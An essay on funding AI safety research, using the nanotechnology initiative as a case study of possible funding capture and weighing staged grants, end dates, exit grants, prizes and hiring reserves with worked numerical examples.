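According to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall believes that a large amount of new funding attracted scientists from older fields, who found it easier to discredit Drexler's programme than to compete with it. Hall calls this the Machiavelli Effect. Drexler made a similar accusation in the abstract of Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*. He said that leaders of a funding coalition had narrowed the meaning of "nanotechnology" to exclude his kind of research, partly because they feared that public alarm would threaten their grants.

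The best-known of those leaders was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had urged Congress to fund the initiative. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that self-copying nanomachines might destroy whole ecosystems. The following year Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that such machines were impossible. The Foresight Institute says he did so to protect the government's funding, but it was Drexler's organisation and is not a neutral source on Smalley's motives.

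The order of events weakens Hall's account. Scientists were already mocking Drexler's ideas in 1991, when one critic called them "nanoreligion", nine years before there was a large programme with funding to compete for. Smalley's article appeared after Congress had approved the first budget, so it can't have secured that budget, though it may have helped to protect later ones. McCray also found no direct evidence that Joy's warning influenced Congress's debate in the summer of 2000.

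A simpler explanation is that Drexler's programme was weak. Physicists objected that the molecular machines in living cells are floppy and work amid constant random jostling, so they don't show that rigid machines with tiny gears could work as well. According to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the government's reviewers thought in 2006 that simple materials and devices could assemble themselves, but that errors become more likely as a design gets more complex, and nobody had demonstrated the method for complex devices. Researchers have learned to perform chemical reactions by moving single atoms with a microscope, but a contributor to The New Atlantis judged this harder and less useful than people had expected.

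The money also seems to have produced a lot. By 2013 a couple of hundred medical therapies related to nanotechnology were on the market or in trials, and universities and national laboratories had nearly 100 new research centres. *A Progress Check* (2021) called the initiative a success, citing the tiny fat particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Physics Today noted that some of this would have happened anyway. A reader of *A Progress Check* similarly objected that a fund manager who earns 2% has not done well if the market returned 10%.

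Merit can probably explain why most of the money went to chemistry and materials science, but it explains less well why Drexler's approach got so little. One per cent of the first year's budget, about $4.6 million, would have paid for some early experiments on whether his machines could work, and the 2006 reviewers did call for experiments. The case is therefore decent evidence of relabelling but weaker evidence of capture.

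The scientists who gained most from the nanotechnology programme were established in older and much larger fields, which suggests that critics of AI safety's incumbents may be worried about the wrong organisations. If billions of dollars become available for "AI safety", Redwood and METR may lose out to general AI laboratories at universities, which can describe their existing work on reliability as safety research and have far more experience of applying for grants.

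### A funder's view of its own grants

The main evidence against capture in AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving. Mendel wrote that as its technical team roughly tripled its staff and its grants, the impact of each dollar stayed "about the same" for both the best and the weakest grants. If most of the extra money had gone to expanding organisations that were already large enough, its impact per dollar should have fallen.

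By the rule of thumb that each doubling of a budget adds equal value, each dollar of the extra $100 million should have been worth, on average, about half as much as the last dollar of 2024. If Mendel is right that there was no such drop, a shortage of staff rather than of good projects had been holding down total spending. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that other major funders describe the same shortage.

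His judgement deserves some weight, since few people know these grants better. But he was writing to recruit grantmakers, and an organisation that has just tripled its spending would find it awkward to conclude that the new grants were worse. More importantly, he wrote in late 2025, when most of that year's projects had barely begun, so he could compare how promising the grants looked but not what they had achieved.

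The same people, with the same ideas about good research, judged both the old grants and the new ones. If they undervalue unfamiliar work, they will do so in both years, and the comparison will show no difference. They also can't easily see what happened to the groups they rejected. The average could stay steady even if many better projects never got any money.

The expansion could have been worthwhile even if the claim isn't exactly true. If impact per dollar fell by 30% while grants grew 3.5 times, total impact still grew almost 2.5 times. The loss from capture would be the difference between that impact and what the same $140 million could have achieved with a better mix of recipients. Average impact per dollar can't show that difference.

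### What would show capture

The obvious thing to measure is newcomers' share of grants before and after a surge of money. The answer depends a lot on how one counts. Manifund's mid-2026 figures for 2025 include both the number of grants and the total for four funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
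| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

Manifund made about 41% of these grants with just over 1% of the money. If most of its grants go to newcomers, the field looks very open by number of grants but much less open by amount of money. Newcomers who can get $26,000 but never $1 million will stay small.

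Someone would also have to decide who counts as new. Resolution, for example, is a new organisation made up largely of existing teams. Counting it as a newcomer would make its $160 million grant look like evidence of openness. It would be better to record whether the people in charge had received a large grant before.

Even then, a falling share for newcomers doesn't necessarily mean that money is being misallocated. Suppose they get $30 million out of $100 million one year and $60 million out of $400 million two years later. Their share has halved while their income has doubled. That split is reasonable if the number of good new projects also doubled and the established groups had room to grow.

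Comparing results would be more informative. If grantmakers hold newcomers to a higher standard, newcomers who barely got funded should later do better than incumbents who barely got funded. For example, a funder might accept renewals she expects to produce 6 units of value per dollar but require 9 from newcomers. Moving money from the weakest renewals to the newcomers she narrowly rejected would then do more good. To make this comparison, funders would have to keep their scores for all applications, including rejected ones, and wait several years for results that are hard to judge.

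Funders could find out sooner how much reputation helps established organisations by asking a second set of reviewers to score some proposals with the names removed. Any drop in those organisations' scores would be an upper limit on favouritism in the scoring, because some of the help is fair, since a good record is a reason to expect good work.

Researchers could start on the first of these measures now, because Coefficient Giving publishes many but not all of its grants. They would need to settle their definition of a newcomer and record the 2026 figures before Anthropic's employees start giving on a large scale.

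## Ways to build capacity that can be redirected or closed

Nobody will know how well the new donations were spent until years after the money has gone out. Until then, funders can at least build capacity in ways that make their mistakes easier to correct.

Capacity is reversible if someone can easily redirect it or end it. Some capacity is easy to change in only one of these ways. A team of good general engineers is easy to redirect, but closing it puts people out of work, while a one-year contest is hard to repurpose but ends on its own. A funder is reasonably safe if either option is easy.

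Reversibility can be worth some sacrifice. In the earlier model, reducing the switching loss from 0.9 to 0.5 gains the early builder 16, more than the 10 she spent on the capacity. But every method has drawbacks, and an organisation that used all of them at once might struggle to hire anyone good.

### End dates

A planned end date mainly reduces the risk that an organisation will outlive its purpose, because somebody has to argue for continuing it rather than, as is usually the case, for closing it.

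Convergent Research, an American nonprofit founded in 2021, sets up "focused research organisations". Each has 10 to 30 staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years to build a tool or dataset that other scientists need. From the start, each is supposed to plan who will look after its work when it ends, such as a permanent foundation, a government or a company. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, by Convergent's founders, Marblestone and Gamick, reports that recruitment was not a serious obstacle, although people had worried that good scientists might not give up the security of a university post. Some senior people could, however, earn far more at technology companies.

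They were describing their own model, and the first of these organisations were only beginning to close or move on in 2025. The model also suits work that can be finished in a fixed time. A team could build a large set of AI models with planted flaws in four years, but it couldn't promise to understand deception in AI systems by then.

Foundations can have end dates too. Atlantic Philanthropies, which gave away more than $8 billion, decided in 2002 to spend everything, made its last grants in 2016 and planned to close in 2020. According to its *Operating for Limited Life* (2020), it worried that staff would leave too soon, so it published a severance formula that rewarded long service and paid the full amount to anyone who left within three months of their planned date. Everyone got at least six months' notice. Some departing staff also received fellowships that paid 80% to 100% of their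 salary for up to a year at another organisation in the field. Staff called the severance plan generous, but few AI safety nonprofits could afford it.

The closing date also made Atlantic Philanthropies slower to change course. As the date approached, staff wanted more certainty that each grant would succeed, and the foundation later thought it had stuck too closely to its plans. In an account of its final years, Atlantic wrote that "more and more decisions become irreversible" as the end approaches. For most of the previous decade, the date had made too little difference, and Atlantic sometimes acted as if it would last forever. In a survey of 850 foundations, described by Nonprofit Quarterly, those with a limited life were difficult to tell from the others. An end date probably has to be close to affect what people do, so a three-year limit would be more useful for an AI safety group than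 a fifteen-year one.

Programme managers at DARPA, the US military's research agency, serve fixed terms, typically of less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. *Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, describes the managers' authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively as a key part of how the agency works. A fixed term limits the damage a manager with poor judgement can do, because a successor can drop a failing approach without losing face.

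AI safety grantmakers have similar power, but fixed terms would be hard to staff. DARPA has to replace about 20% of its programme managers every year, according to a contributor to *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*. At that rate, AI safety would have to replace 6 to 12 of its 30 to 60 grantmakers a year, when it already has too few. It would take less hiring to keep the grantmakers and have them swap grantees every three years, so that someone new decides on each renewal.

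### Grants in stages

A funder can also release a grant in stages, paying for enough work to test an idea before committing to the rest. This reduces misdirection and gives a group less time to become attached to an approach that isn't working.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) recently used a stage in this way. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme aims to develop tools for proving mathematically that software and control systems are safe. As part of the programme, ARIA (2025) planned to give a single organisation £18 million for machine learning research. According to an archived call on ARIA's programme page, it first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then stopped the competition close to the October 2025 application deadline.

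David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably soon exist anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants, but it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it.

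ARIA avoided committing about 30% of the programme's budget to work that its director no longer thought very valuable. It later dropped another planned round of funding, but let existing projects run to their scheduled end and left the contracts for its main tools unchanged. Part of the burden fell on applicants, because the competition was open to teams that had received no money to prepare, and any that applied did the work for nothing.

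Funding in stages can do harm if each stage depends on the success of the one before. A researcher might have to choose between a safe project, which has a 90% chance of working and would be worth 2, and a risky one, which has a 30% chance and would be worth 10. The risky project is worth 3 on average and the safe one 1.8, so her funder would prefer the risky one. But if she loses her grant when the project fails, she has a 70% chance of losing it with the risky project and only 10% with the safe one, so she will probably choose the safe one.

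The best evidence that this happens comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a rich private funder, appointed in the mid-1990s. HHMI supported them for five years at a time and let them change projects freely. Its first review was lenient, and anyone it dropped got two more years of reduced funding. The paper compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Those grants were shorter, paid for a specified project and ended abruptly if the NIH didn't renew them.

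Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose earlier careers most resembled those of the HHMI group, then compared how each group's work changed. The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations, and they were more likely to move into new topics. They also had more failures, with 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. If HHMI had simply picked people who were about to do well, those people should have had fewer failures.

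However, HHMI's grants were also larger, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from patience. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to separate the effects of size and length by asking 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant. They randomly varied its size between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years, then asked which two changes it would enable the professor to make. Longer grants made professors more willing to take on risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Making a grant 15% to 30% larger or longer changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

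The survey asked about hypothetical grants, and only 3% of professors completed it. HHMI's scientists actually had the money and the freedom, and their work changed a great deal. The survey is still a useful warning for AI safety, where hardly anyone has tenure. A three-year grant to a nonprofit may not make its researchers any bolder if they are on one-year contracts.

A funder can keep the stages and reduce the harm by paying for what people learn. A team might have a year to find out whether its method detects planted flaws in a model, and a clear "no" would count as a good result and earn its members money for a different project. Convergent moved in a similar direction. It began with fixed numerical milestones like those in DARPA's contracts, but found that nobody could predict the right ones years ahead. Its organisations now revise their near-term goals several times a year and keep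 a few points at which they decide whether the whole project still makes sense. (Its website is behind its practice, since Convergent Research's *About FROs* still promises "pre-specified, quantifiable technical milestones".)

### Final grants

A final grant pays an organisation for a limited time after its funder has decided to leave. It reduces the harm to staff, which makes it easier for funders to end support when they should. Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 to the Center for AI Safety, enough to run it for about a year. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025) gave $916,374 over two years to an online fellowship for young people interested in research.

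The Center for AI Safety was still operating in 2026, so an organisation can lose a funder without closing. We can't tell whether the final grant kept the centre open, because it might have found other donors quickly without the grant.

If a funder spends $100 million a year, ends a tenth of her grants annually and gives each of those groups a final year of money, she will spend about $10 million a year on work she has decided to stop funding. But she may save more than that if offering a final year means she no longer renews weak grants out of guilt.

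Atlantic Philanthropies' experience suggests that one year can be too short for a group that depends on a single funder. Several of its programme directors wished they had reduced their support more gradually. Some grantees kept expecting money after Atlantic told them there would be no more. Atlantic also encouraged small groups with similar aims to merge, but few would do more than work together. AI safety groups that get most of their income from Coefficient Giving could easily have the same difficulty.

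### General skills

Training in general skills lowers the switching loss. By the earlier formula, a trainee's skills keep 70% of their value after two years if half of them are general, and 82% if 70% of them are. A fellowship could teach general skills by having fellows test the same claim with two different methods or review one another's experiments.

Fellows with broader training would have less time to master any one tool, which could make them less useful to their first employer. If the training makes a fellow more than about 15% less valuable at the start, she will still be behind after two years. Broader training is therefore better for people who may have to wait for a job than for someone a particular team wants to hire next month.

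### Spreading grant decisions

Spreading decisions over independent people makes it less likely that one funder's blind spot will keep a good idea from getting any money. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of recognising and funding a good but unusual project. If four funders judge it independently, there is a 76% chance that at least one will fund it.

Having several funders also gives weak projects more chances. If each funder has a 10% chance of mistakenly backing a weak project, the chance that at least one of four independent funders backs it is 34%. Out of 10 good projects and 90 weak ones, a single funder would back about 3 good ones and 9 weak ones, while four funders would back about 8 good ones and 31 weak ones. More good work gets started, but the share of funded projects that are good falls from 25% to 20%.

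This trade is reasonable for a first grant of $50,000 but bad for a grant of $20 million. Independent people could make many small grants, and larger funders could then choose among the resulting projects. The weak projects would be easy to end. Some projects are dangerous even when small, though, so work that could do harm should need more than one person's approval. The FTX Future Fund checked its regrantors' choices for this reason, though it otherwise let them choose freely.

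These figures also assume that the four really judge independently, which grantmakers who trained together may not.

### Prizes

A funder who offers a prize pays only for a result, so she has no staff to lay off or organisation to keep running. She also doesn't have to guess in advance who will succeed. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) describes a $1,433,000 grant that mainly supported a fellowship but also paid for prizes in safety competitions at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

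Prize contestants bear the risk instead of the funder. If ten equally good teams compete for a single $1 million prize, each has expected winnings of $100,000, and nine will get nothing. A team that would have to spend $150,000 to compete has no financial reason to enter. People with salaries from a university or company can afford to try anyway, so prizes may favour established groups almost as much as grants do.

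Prizes also need a result that judges can recognise. They could work well for finding planted flaws or breaking a safeguard, but poorly for deciding which problems matter. AI agents make this limit more important because they can already raise scores on a known benchmark easily, sometimes just by rerunning until they get lucky. A prize for a benchmark score would now partly reward whoever ran the most agents, so judges would need to test winning entries on problems nobody had seen.

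### Reserves and fixed-term posts

Reserves protect an organisation if donations come late or not at all. A related rule is that an organisation should offer permanent jobs only when it already has the money to pay for them.

Imagine a research group with 50 staff and a budget of $10 million a year, or $200,000 per person. It expects donations to raise its budget to $30 million in two years. An early funder gives it $40 million to prepare, and the group could use this in two ways:

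- **Full hiring.** It recruits 100 people now on permanent contracts. They cost $20 million a year, so the $40 million runs out just as the new donations are due.
- **Hiring with a reserve.** It recruits 50 people now, which raises its spending to $20 million a year. Two years of their pay uses up $20 million, and the other $20 million is a reserve equal to 12 months of spending. About a third of the new posts (17) are permanent and 33 are fixed-term.

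Severance costs three months' pay for each person the group lays off, and recruiting and training a replacement costs six months' pay. Work loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. The reserve delays 100 person-years of work by about two years, which loses value equal to 36 person-years, or $7.2 million.

| The new donations | Extra cost of full hiring | Extra cost of hiring with a reserve |
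|---|---|---|
| Come on time | None | $7.2 million from delay, plus some months of vacancies while it fills 50 more posts |
| Come a year late | $15 million: $5 million to lay off 100 people and $10 million to replace them | $7.2 million from delay; nobody loses a job |
| Never come | $5 million to lay off 100 people | $7.2 million from delay; 33 contracts end |

With full hiring, the group has no time to find out whether the donations are late or never coming. It has to lay people off the day the money runs out, or find another $20 million. With a reserve, it can keep all 50 recruits for another year, for $10 million, while it waits to see whether the donations arrive. If they don't, the remaining $10 million would pay the 17 permanent staff for almost three years. By then, if a tenth of the staff leave each year, ordinary departures will have made room for them.

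If the three outcomes are equally likely, full hiring still costs the group slightly less than the reserve, an average of $6.7 million. But the employees it lays off lose money too. If each loses another $50,000 while looking for work, the average total cost is $10 million. A group that considers only its own budget may therefore take a risk that leaves it and its employees worse off overall.

The best choice depends on the odds. If the donations have an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of each other outcome, full hiring costs $3 million on average, including the employees' losses. Full hiring also looks better to a funder who thinks powerful AI is close, because delay then costs more. At 10% a year, by contrast, the reserve costs $3.8 million and is better than full hiring in the equal-odds case, even without counting the employees' losses.

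The comparison probably makes full hiring look better than it is, because 100 recruits would need about 20 managers at once if each manager can direct four people. If 40 of the 200 extra person-years were wasted for lack of supervision, full hiring would cost another $8 million whatever the donors did. The smaller plan needs ten managers, who could take ten of the permanent posts. The other seven permanent posts could go to people who might become managers later, since the group would need about ten more managers if the donations came.

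If the group had to pay 15% more to fill fixed-term jobs, 33 posts would cost about $1 million a year extra. Some excellent candidates would refuse at any realistic salary, especially if they have children or need a visa. Those who accept may avoid risky research, as Myers and Tham's results for professors without tenure suggest. The group could give its most uncertain projects to permanent staff and use fixed-term posts for work with a clear end, such as building a tool.

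Reserves are also expensive for a whole field. Ten groups like this one would hold $200 million in reserve. If each had an independent 20% chance of needing $10 million in a given year, they could share a pool of $40 million, which would be enough in about 97% of years. But groups waiting for donations from Anthropic's staff could all run short in the same year, so their pool would need to be $100 million, held in something other than AI shares.
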